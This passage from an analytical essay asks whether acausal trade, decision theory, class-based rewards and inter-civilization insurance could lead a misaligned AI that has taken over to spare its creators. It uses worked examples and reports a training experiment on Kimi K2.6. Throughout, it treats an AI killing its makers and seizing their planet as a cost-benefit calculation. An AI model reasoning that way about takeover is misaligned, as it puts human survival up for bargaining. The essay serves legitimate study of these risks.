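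Some training methods may even favour CDT. DiGiovanni cites work by Bell and colleagues on reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards. They showed that, under some assumptions, methods that learn a value for each action can settle only on choices that still look best to an agent that expects to make them. In Newcomb's problem, the only such choice is to take both boxes.

DiGiovanni's argument closely fits the bargain over the Earth. Distant planets give an AI no advantage over rivals in its own world, so competition there can't favour AIs that spare their creators to earn those planets. But it probably won't eliminate such AIs either, because they make the sacrifice only after they have won. An AI's choice at that point will depend on how the habits it learned in training carry over to a situation it never met there.

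An experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, shows that such habits can spread. Researchers trained it on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got one point if both cooperated and nothing if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, it got two points and the other lost one. The researchers scored answers in groups of 16, each by how well it would do, on average, against the other 15.

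Suppose ten copies cooperate and six betray. Each cooperator faces nine other cooperators and six betrayers and averages 0.2 points, while each betrayer faces ten cooperators and five other betrayers and averages 1.33. Training therefore strengthens betrayal, even though every copy would get one point if they all cooperated.

After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct decision theory. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 of its answers switched from EDT to CDT and two switched the other way. The researchers designed the training to produce this effect cheaply, and they thought it very unlikely that companies would train real products this way. Further training might also reverse the effect. Still, training AIs against each other is a simple idea that many civilizations could have, so its effects may be easier to predict across worlds than those of a web forum.

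Even if distant agents could predict an AI's decision theory, they wouldn't know everything about how it makes decisions. DiGiovanni points out that two agents with the same theory may describe a problem differently, notice different evidence and take different shortcuts. Two AIs that both follow evidential decision theory could therefore disagree about whether anyone is likely to reward them, and treat their creators differently as a result.

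### Norms that many civilizations could guess

Andrew Critch, who proved the theorem about FairBots with limited computing power, suggested in 2023 that civilizations should pay less attention to bargains with particular partners and more to norms that many civilizations could work out independently. He calls this acausal normalcy. Two civilizations have to know each other's tastes to trade paperclips for animal welfare, but each can look for a norm just by asking what beings who are asking the same question would broadly accept. Critch thinks moral philosophers have long been doing roughly this.

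The question seems circular, because whether a norm is worth following depends on whether others will follow it. Critch answers with Payor's lemma, which is simpler than Löb's theorem. Let x be the statement that all the civilizations in some group follow a certain norm, and let T be the statement "if x is provable, then x is true". Assume the civilizations follow the norm if T is provable.

1. If x is true, T is true as well, since T says only that x is true under a certain condition.
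2. Anyone can prove step 1, so if x is provable, T is provable too.
3. By assumption, if T is provable, x is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together show that if x is provable, x is true. This is T.
5. Steps 1 to 4 are a proof of T, so T is provable.
6. By assumption, x is true, and all the civilizations follow the norm.

No civilization has to simulate another, so there is no infinite regress. But the lemma holds for any norm that meets the assumption, good or bad, and doesn't identify which norm civilizations will actually consider.

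Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means getting consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing it. A rule against entering someone's home without permission is easier to guess than one about following each season's fashions, because anyone who thinks about a home can expect others to notice its walls. An AI that kills its makers and takes their planet clearly violates a norm of this kind. A payer and an AI that had each worked out the norm might therefore agree on what deserves a reward without knowing much else about each other.

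This would make the prediction problem much easier, but Critch doesn't think it would save us. He strongly suspects that acausal norms aren't compelling enough for AIs to discover and obey them automatically, and notes that humans often treat each other badly despite having similar norms. One reader asked why a society of advanced civilizations would protect humans, who can contribute so little to it. Distant agents who care about people for their own sake would have a reason to protect them, but others might not.

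In 2024, Bostrom used "cosmic host" to mean powerful beings, such as advanced civilizations or the owners of simulations, whose preferences or agreements might set norms on the largest scale. He argued that we may have prudential as well as moral reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms. A misaligned AI could have the same prudential reasons if it could work out what the host wants.

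Wei Dai doubted that anyone could easily do so. He first asked Critch why civilizations would settle on norms at all, when each could write down exactly what it values and merge its goals with everyone else's. Critch replied that merging is itself risky and needs boundaries. The parties have to agree on a formula for combining their goals, and a partner might exaggerate its preferences beforehand to get a larger share.

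Dai also gives a stronger reason to doubt that AIs will infer a norm of sparing their creators. He thinks AI poses a very high risk to humanity and sees no reason to consider humanity unusual, so most distant agents may be misaligned AIs that other civilizations built by accident. Human moral philosophy would then be a poor guide to what most of them accept.

Suppose that misaligned AIs control 99% of the resources that distant agents hold, and that civilizations which reward an AI for sparing its creators control the other 1%. If the misaligned AIs don't care what happens to anyone else's creators, they don't reduce the value of the civilizations' offers. But if misaligned AIs with 1% of the total resources rewarded killing creators as generously, and predicted it as well, the two sets of offers would cancel out.

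We can't easily predict which norm such AIs would support. Critch argues that most species exist because they want to, and so won't accept a norm against their own existence. By the same reasoning, AIs that gained control by killing their makers have little reason to accept a norm against doing so. They might prefer a norm that protects whoever already controls a territory, which is just as easy to guess but doesn't protect humans who have already lost theirs. But an AI that plans to build successors more intelligent than itself will soon be a creator too, so it may want powerful AIs to spare their creators.

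## Whether a reward based on a class gives each AI a reason

A civilization can know that 60% of the AIs in some class spare their creators without knowing which ones do. If it gives every member of the class the same reward, an AI that kills its creators gets as many planets as one that spares them. Suppose the class has a million members, nearly all of them spare their creators, and each receives ten planets multiplied by the share that do. If one AI kills its creators instead, it lowers that share by a millionth, so it loses a hundred-thousandth of a planet and gains the whole Earth. Every other member can reason the same way, and if they all do, all the creators die and the civilization gives away no planets.

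### How groups of people keep a good name

The economics paper *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1996) studies a similar problem among people. It treats a group's reputation as the sum of its members' reputations. Outsiders know only a little about what any one member has done, so they also judge members by how the group has behaved. According to Tirole's 1993 working paper of the same title, no member would have an incentive to protect the group's good name if outsiders saw nothing of what individuals did, and the group's name wouldn't matter if outsiders saw everything.

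In his main model, customers meet suppliers one at a time and offer each either a valuable job or a lesser one in which cheating does less harm. Some suppliers are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists. In the simplest version, a customer learns of a supplier's past cheating with probability x. If customers trust suppliers with no known record of cheating, an opportunist stays honest as long as

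G < x × δ × (B − b)

G is the gain from cheating on one job, B − b is how much more the supplier earns from the valuable job than from the lesser one, and δ is the weight it gives the next period relative to this one. The condition has the same form as the accuracy condition for sparing, with x in place of the prediction gap. When x is zero, no reward for being trustworthy is large enough to meet the condition.

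The same group of people can also get stuck in a bad state, where customers trust nobody and honesty earns an opportunist nothing. Tirole shows that a single period of widespread cheating can put a group there permanently. Those who cheated remain in the group and customers can't tell newcomers from them, so newcomers have too little to gain from honesty. AIs in separate worlds have no common history, but distrust could still sustain itself if payers made no offer to a class of AIs they expected to kill. Payers have little reason to withhold an offer to pay in proportion to sparing, though, because it uses no resources if no AI spares anyone.

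Car buyers don't know which workers built their car, and respond only to the maker's reputation. The workers still have a reason to be careful, because the firm may notice bad work and fire them. A class of AIs has no manager, and its members can't observe or punish each other. The agents offering the reward can exclude a killer only if they can predict that AI individually or define the class more narrowly. The members may still have a reason not to kill if their decisions are linked.

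### AIs that decide together

Let λ be the fraction of the class that decides as a particular AI does, because those AIs reason about the problem in the same way. If that AI follows EDT or FDT, it should expect the share that spares to be higher by λ if it spares than if it kills. Suppose payers give each member r multiplied by the share that spares. Sparing is then the better policy when

m × r × λ > c

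so λ takes the place of the prediction gap. Like the accuracy condition, this is a reconstruction and not a published theorem.

The link between decisions doesn't have to be perfect. If an AI's choice to spare makes it expect every other member to be five percentage points more likely to spare, λ is about 0.05. For exact copies in the same situation, λ is 1, and distant agents who know only how the class behaves can influence its members as effectively as those who predict each one.

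For an AI that follows CDT and knows it is in the original world, λ is effectively zero, because its choice has no causal effect on what the others do. The possibility of being in a simulation helps much less here than in Matolcsi's scheme, where a simulated AI earns its own ten planets and a 9% chance of being simulated is enough. Suppose distant agents run a thousand simulations to estimate the share of AIs that spare humanity, and reward every AI in proportion to that share. A simulated AI's choice then changes its own reward by only a hundredth of a planet, so it would give up a planet only if it were more than 99% sure that it was in one of those simulations.

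A reward based on a class can give some AIs a reason to spare their creators even if many others in the class never do. Suppose a class has 100 members, each with a different goal. Twenty decide together, and the other 80 kill whatever happens. The payers offer ten planets, at equal measure, for each planet an AI gives up by sparing. If the twenty spare, the payers give away 200 planets, split equally among all 100 members. Each of the twenty gives up one planet and receives two, so it gains one on balance. The 80 AIs that killed their creators receive 160 planets, and the twenty that spared theirs receive 40. The payers still save one population for every ten planets, as they planned. If only nine AIs had decided together, each would have received 0.9 planets for giving up one, so they would have killed too.

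The killers' share is worthless to the twenty only because the members of the class want different things. If all 100 want paperclips and care about the total across all worlds, the killers' 160 planets become paperclips as well. The twenty give up 20 planets and the class gains 200, so the offer is as attractive as it would be with perfect prediction. Free riders therefore weaken the incentive most when the distant agents group AIs by something other than their goals, such as their origin or decision theory.

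The distant agents' rule for giving the reward also matters. Suppose they give the full ten planets if at least half the class spares, and nothing otherwise. The twenty can't reach half alone, so they have no reason to spare. If the class consists of five groups of twenty that each decide together, one group's choice changes the reward only when exactly two of the other four groups spare. Each group then has to predict the others, and if it expects them all to kill, it kills. If the reward is instead proportional to the share of the class that spares, each group has the same reason to spare whatever the others do.

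### Narrow and broad classes

Distant agents can strengthen the incentive by dividing a class into parts and rewarding each part according to the share of its AIs that spare. Suppose they split the 100 AIs into two halves, and 15 of the 20 that decide together fall into the first half. If the 20 spare, those 15 get three planets each, because 30% of their half spares. The other five get one planet each, exactly what they give up, so they no longer have a reason to spare. The 20 get an average of 2.5 planets each, compared with two without the split. If the distant agents know the share in every part, splitting a class never lowers this average, because AIs that spare are mostly in the parts where sparing is common.

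Narrower classes also require more knowledge. As a class shrinks, the distant agents have fewer similar cases to learn from, until they are again predicting a single AI. Let g measure how closely their estimate follows the true share. It is 1 if the estimate rises by one percentage point whenever the share does, and 0 if the estimate is unrelated to what the AIs do. The expected reward for sparing becomes m × r × g × λ. The figures in this table are invented and assume an offer of ten planets for one at equal measure.

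| Class | λ | g | Ten planets are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misaligned AIs | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Those that reject CDT | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Those that also share a training method | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| One AI and its exact copies | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Only AIs in the third class have a reason to spare others. The first two classes include too many AIs whose decisions are unrelated, and the distant agents know too little about the last. An AI also has to guess which class the distant agents will put it in. A young AI can much more easily guess that they might treat AIs that reject CDT as a class than guess exactly where they would divide one training method from another.

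### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Cooperation between distant agents might not require anyone to predict a particular partner. Oesterheld (2017) argued in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that agents with different goals can all gain by giving some weight to each other's values. Researchers now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is big enough, it contains many agents who think about such problems the way we do. An agent that decides to help distant strangers gets evidence that others like it are deciding the same.

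Oesterheld explains the idea with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter asking them to cooperate or defect, and they can't communicate. Cooperating gives each of the other 19 people $2, while defecting gives the defector $5. If everyone cooperates, each gets $38, and if everyone defects, each gets $5. If the others' choices are fixed, defecting brings you $5 more. But if at least three of the other 19 decide as you do, cooperating is the better choice, since their cooperation is worth at least $6 to you.

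An agent may help someone who can never return the help, because similar agents elsewhere who face the same kind of choice may be able to help it. So the reward for sparing humans wouldn't have to come from humanity's relatives. However, Oesterheld holds that an agent gains in this way only by helping others who reason like this themselves. The AI would therefore need to believe that such agents want humans to survive. It would also have to see its own choice to spare humans and a distant civilization's choice to reward it as two cases of deciding to help strangers when helping is easy.

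*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a design for agents that treat their own deliberation as evidence about others who seem to deliberate similarly. When such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, it expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, worked out when this sort of cooperation pays. In his model, each agent has a type, which consists of its values and circumstances, and beliefs about how common the other types are. With a very large number of agents, what an agent does in its own world hardly matters to it compared with what everyone else does. Suppose a randomly chosen agent elsewhere is a payer with probability q and a paperclip maximizer with probability p, and that all of them decide together. A paperclip maximizer then gains from a general policy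 of sparing and paying if

q × r > p × c

This is the accuracy condition with perfect prediction and m = q/p. The loss on the right-hand side comes from all the other paperclip maximizers that also spare.

Treutlein also considers agents whose decisions aren't linked to anyone else's. If only 20% of payers and 20% of paperclip maximizers have linked decisions, both sides of the condition shrink to a fifth and the result doesn't change. But the result can change if an agent thinks that linked decisions are more common among its own type. Suppose payers and paperclip maximizers are equally common, but 20% of the maximizers and only 1% of the payers have linked decisions. If the payers offer ten planets for one, a maximizer's expected gain is 0.1 planets and its expected loss is 0.2, so it should refuse. This seems a serious worry, since an AI probably resembles other AIs more closely than it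 resembles a civilization that kept control of its own AI.

Treutlein proves that if the agents' actions are independent, the only equilibrium is for everyone to pursue their own values. For linked actions, he uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, in which each agent's action is best given what that action indicates about the others. Any outcome that is better for everyone than pursuing their own values separately can be an equilibrium of this kind. The theory therefore permits an outcome in which AIs spare their creators, but doesn't predict it, because too many other outcomes are also equilibria.

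The agents also need to settle on the same compromise. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution as one they might all think of, but finds that the members of a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving and cooperating only with each other. He proves that his model always has a compromise that no subgroup wants to leave, as long as each subgroup expects the worst from the agents outside it. But in some cases every such compromise leaves somebody worse off than if nobody had cooperated, because two agents can help each other in ways that hurt a third. Misaligned AIs might similarly agree on a compromise that suits them and ignores the civilizations that care about humans.

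Research on these questions is at an early stage. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk did some of this work, but the center doesn't currently treat it as a priority, according to its *Overview* of the subject.

### Rough estimates and missing partners

One participant in the online debate thinks that worlds with no contact at all are an extreme case, and that acausal trade is already common on Earth. People often act on predictions of what others will do, in ordinary commerce and in cooperation between ancestors and descendants. They do this without proofs or exact simulations, so rough estimates must be enough.

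*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* gives this some support, because its language models cooperated when all they were told about how alike they were was a single score. They couldn't use the evidence behind the score to build a detailed model of their partner, because they never saw it. Ordinary trade is a weaker precedent, because a merchant who misjudges customers soon finds out. People predicting their distant descendants are a better comparison, since they never learn whether they were right, but they know far more about those descendants than an AI knows about civilizations in other worlds.

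Rough estimates also shrink the trades that remain. Stuart Armstrong calls this the double decrease, and illustrates it with two agents that can each benefit the other but lose more with each further unit they give. An agent that has given x units of benefit loses x per unit at the margin. If both agents certainly exist, each gives one unit, losing half a unit in total, and receives one unit in return, for an overall gain of half a unit.

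If each agent thinks the other exists with probability q, it gives only q units, because by giving more it would lose more than it could expect in return. It loses q²/2 by giving q units and can expect to receive q², so its net gain is q²/2. If q is one half, the gain is an eighth of a unit. That is a quarter of what it would be if the other agent were certain to exist, because the other agent is half as likely to exist and gives half as much if it does.

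Treutlein found that the size of this effect depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value. His example has two equally common types with equal resources, and each can spend some on the other's goals. An agent may still expect most of the agents it trades with to be of its own type. The table applies his formulas to two cases. In the first, value rises with the square root of resources. In the second, each agent has a billion units to spend, and value rises with the logarithm of resources, which flattens out faster.

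| Chance that another agent has the other goals | Gain from trade, square root | Gain from trade, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 41% | 93% |
| 1 in 4 | 5% | 30% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.6% | 9% |

Sparing the Earth is closer to an all-or-nothing choice. With ten planets on offer at equal measure, and members that all want different things, an AI has a sufficient reason to spare whether λ is 0.2 or 0.15. But if λ falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the agents offering the reward respond by cutting it from ten planets to five, the expected reward falls from two planets to half a planet, and the AI kills its creators. Armstrong allows that there could be enough potential partners for a lot of trade to happen anyway, although each agent could only guess at its partners.

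### Insurance between civilizations

Greenblatt and Soares have argued about whether civilizations could form a class and insure each other against their own AIs. Each member would have a policy of using some of its resources to save members that lost control of their AIs, if it kept control of its own. In Soares's summary, each civilization that keeps control uses a millionth of its resources this way. Even if only one in a thousand keeps control, and the AIs want a thousand times as much as they give up, each of the others could expect about a trillionth of a universe.

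The survivors look for members of the class that died and extend this protection only to those that would have contributed if they had lived. This solves the free-rider problem, but it requires predicting what each civilization would have done, which rewarding by class was supposed to avoid.

Soares objects that survivors who can predict this well can also tell which civilizations were likely to fail. Health insurers that can identify smokers charge them more or turn them away. Competent civilizations might treat incompetent ones the same way, and Soares thinks humanity is one of the incompetent ones.

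The effect can be large. Suppose there are 100 competent civilizations, of which 90 survive, and 100 incompetent ones, of which one survives. Saving each dead civilization takes half a millionth of a universe. If all the civilizations form one pool, the 91 survivors can save all 109 of the dead by giving up about 0.6 millionths of a universe each. If the competent civilizations form their own pool, their survivors can save their 10 dead by giving up only about 0.06 millionths each. The one survivor in the other pool can save only two of its 99 dead if it gives up a millionth.

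Greenblatt answers that all the civilizations would have agreed to a single pool before they knew how competent they were. In the example, a single pool is almost certain to save a civilization that might turn out to be either kind, while separate pools save only 12 of the 109 dead civilizations. An updateless civilization would stay in the single pool even after learning which kind it was.

Soares replies that an agent that ignores a fact gives up whatever it could have gained by using it. If someone offers to pay you as long as your decision doesn't depend on some fact, you should accept only if the payment is larger than the value of that information. You might lose very little by ignoring a distant digit of pi, but Soares thinks a civilization's competence is closely tied to how well it reasons. He compares the insurance to a contract that becomes void if you read the small print. A competent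 civilization would suspect a trick and could find better uses for its resources. For example, if it worried that a few rogues at home would launch an AI too early, it might offer to reward that AI directly, since it could predict fairly well what the AI would want.

Greenblatt denied that the plan requires anyone to fool more competent civilizations, since the pool could be limited to those that look about as competent as ours. He understood Soares to put the chance of an AI takeover here at about 85%, and thought that even in the worst tenth of the cases where it happens, more than one in a thousand similar civilizations would keep control. If exactly one in a thousand kept control, and each of those used a millionth of its resources for the plan, every dead civilization could expect about a billionth of a universe. That would make up for a year's delay by Ord's figure of one part in 5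 billion, but not by Matolcsi's higher figure for a universe with expanding aliens.

Soares thought that the failures in such a pool might be almost perfectly correlated. If aligning an AI is far too hard for any civilization at our level, they all fail and none is left to provide the reward. If each has a 15% chance of success and their fates are independent, about 15% of a large pool will almost always survive. If they all share the same fate, there is an 85% chance that none survive. Partners who reason as we do are the most likely to make the same decision about insurance, but they may also be the most likely to make the same fatal mistakes. The best partners would make decisions the way we do but face different risks.

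Another commenter thought Soares had overestimated how hard it would be to ignore competence, because a surviving civilization's aligned AI would decide whether to hand over resources. Its makers' competence is not part of how that AI reasons, so it could ignore that fact as easily as a digit of pi. The commenter guessed that some form of insurance had a 30% chance of saving a substantial part of humanity after a takeover, if nothing requiring fewer resources did. Soares expected insurance to provide little compared with what nearby aliens might give for recordings of people's brains, or what kind civilizations might give without any bargain. The commenter's point shows that a successful AI could ignore its makers' competence, but not that it would have a reason to. In the example with two kinds of civilization, each competent survivor would lose about half a millionth of its universe by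 ignoring competence, and almost all the benefit would go to strangers who were always likely to fail.
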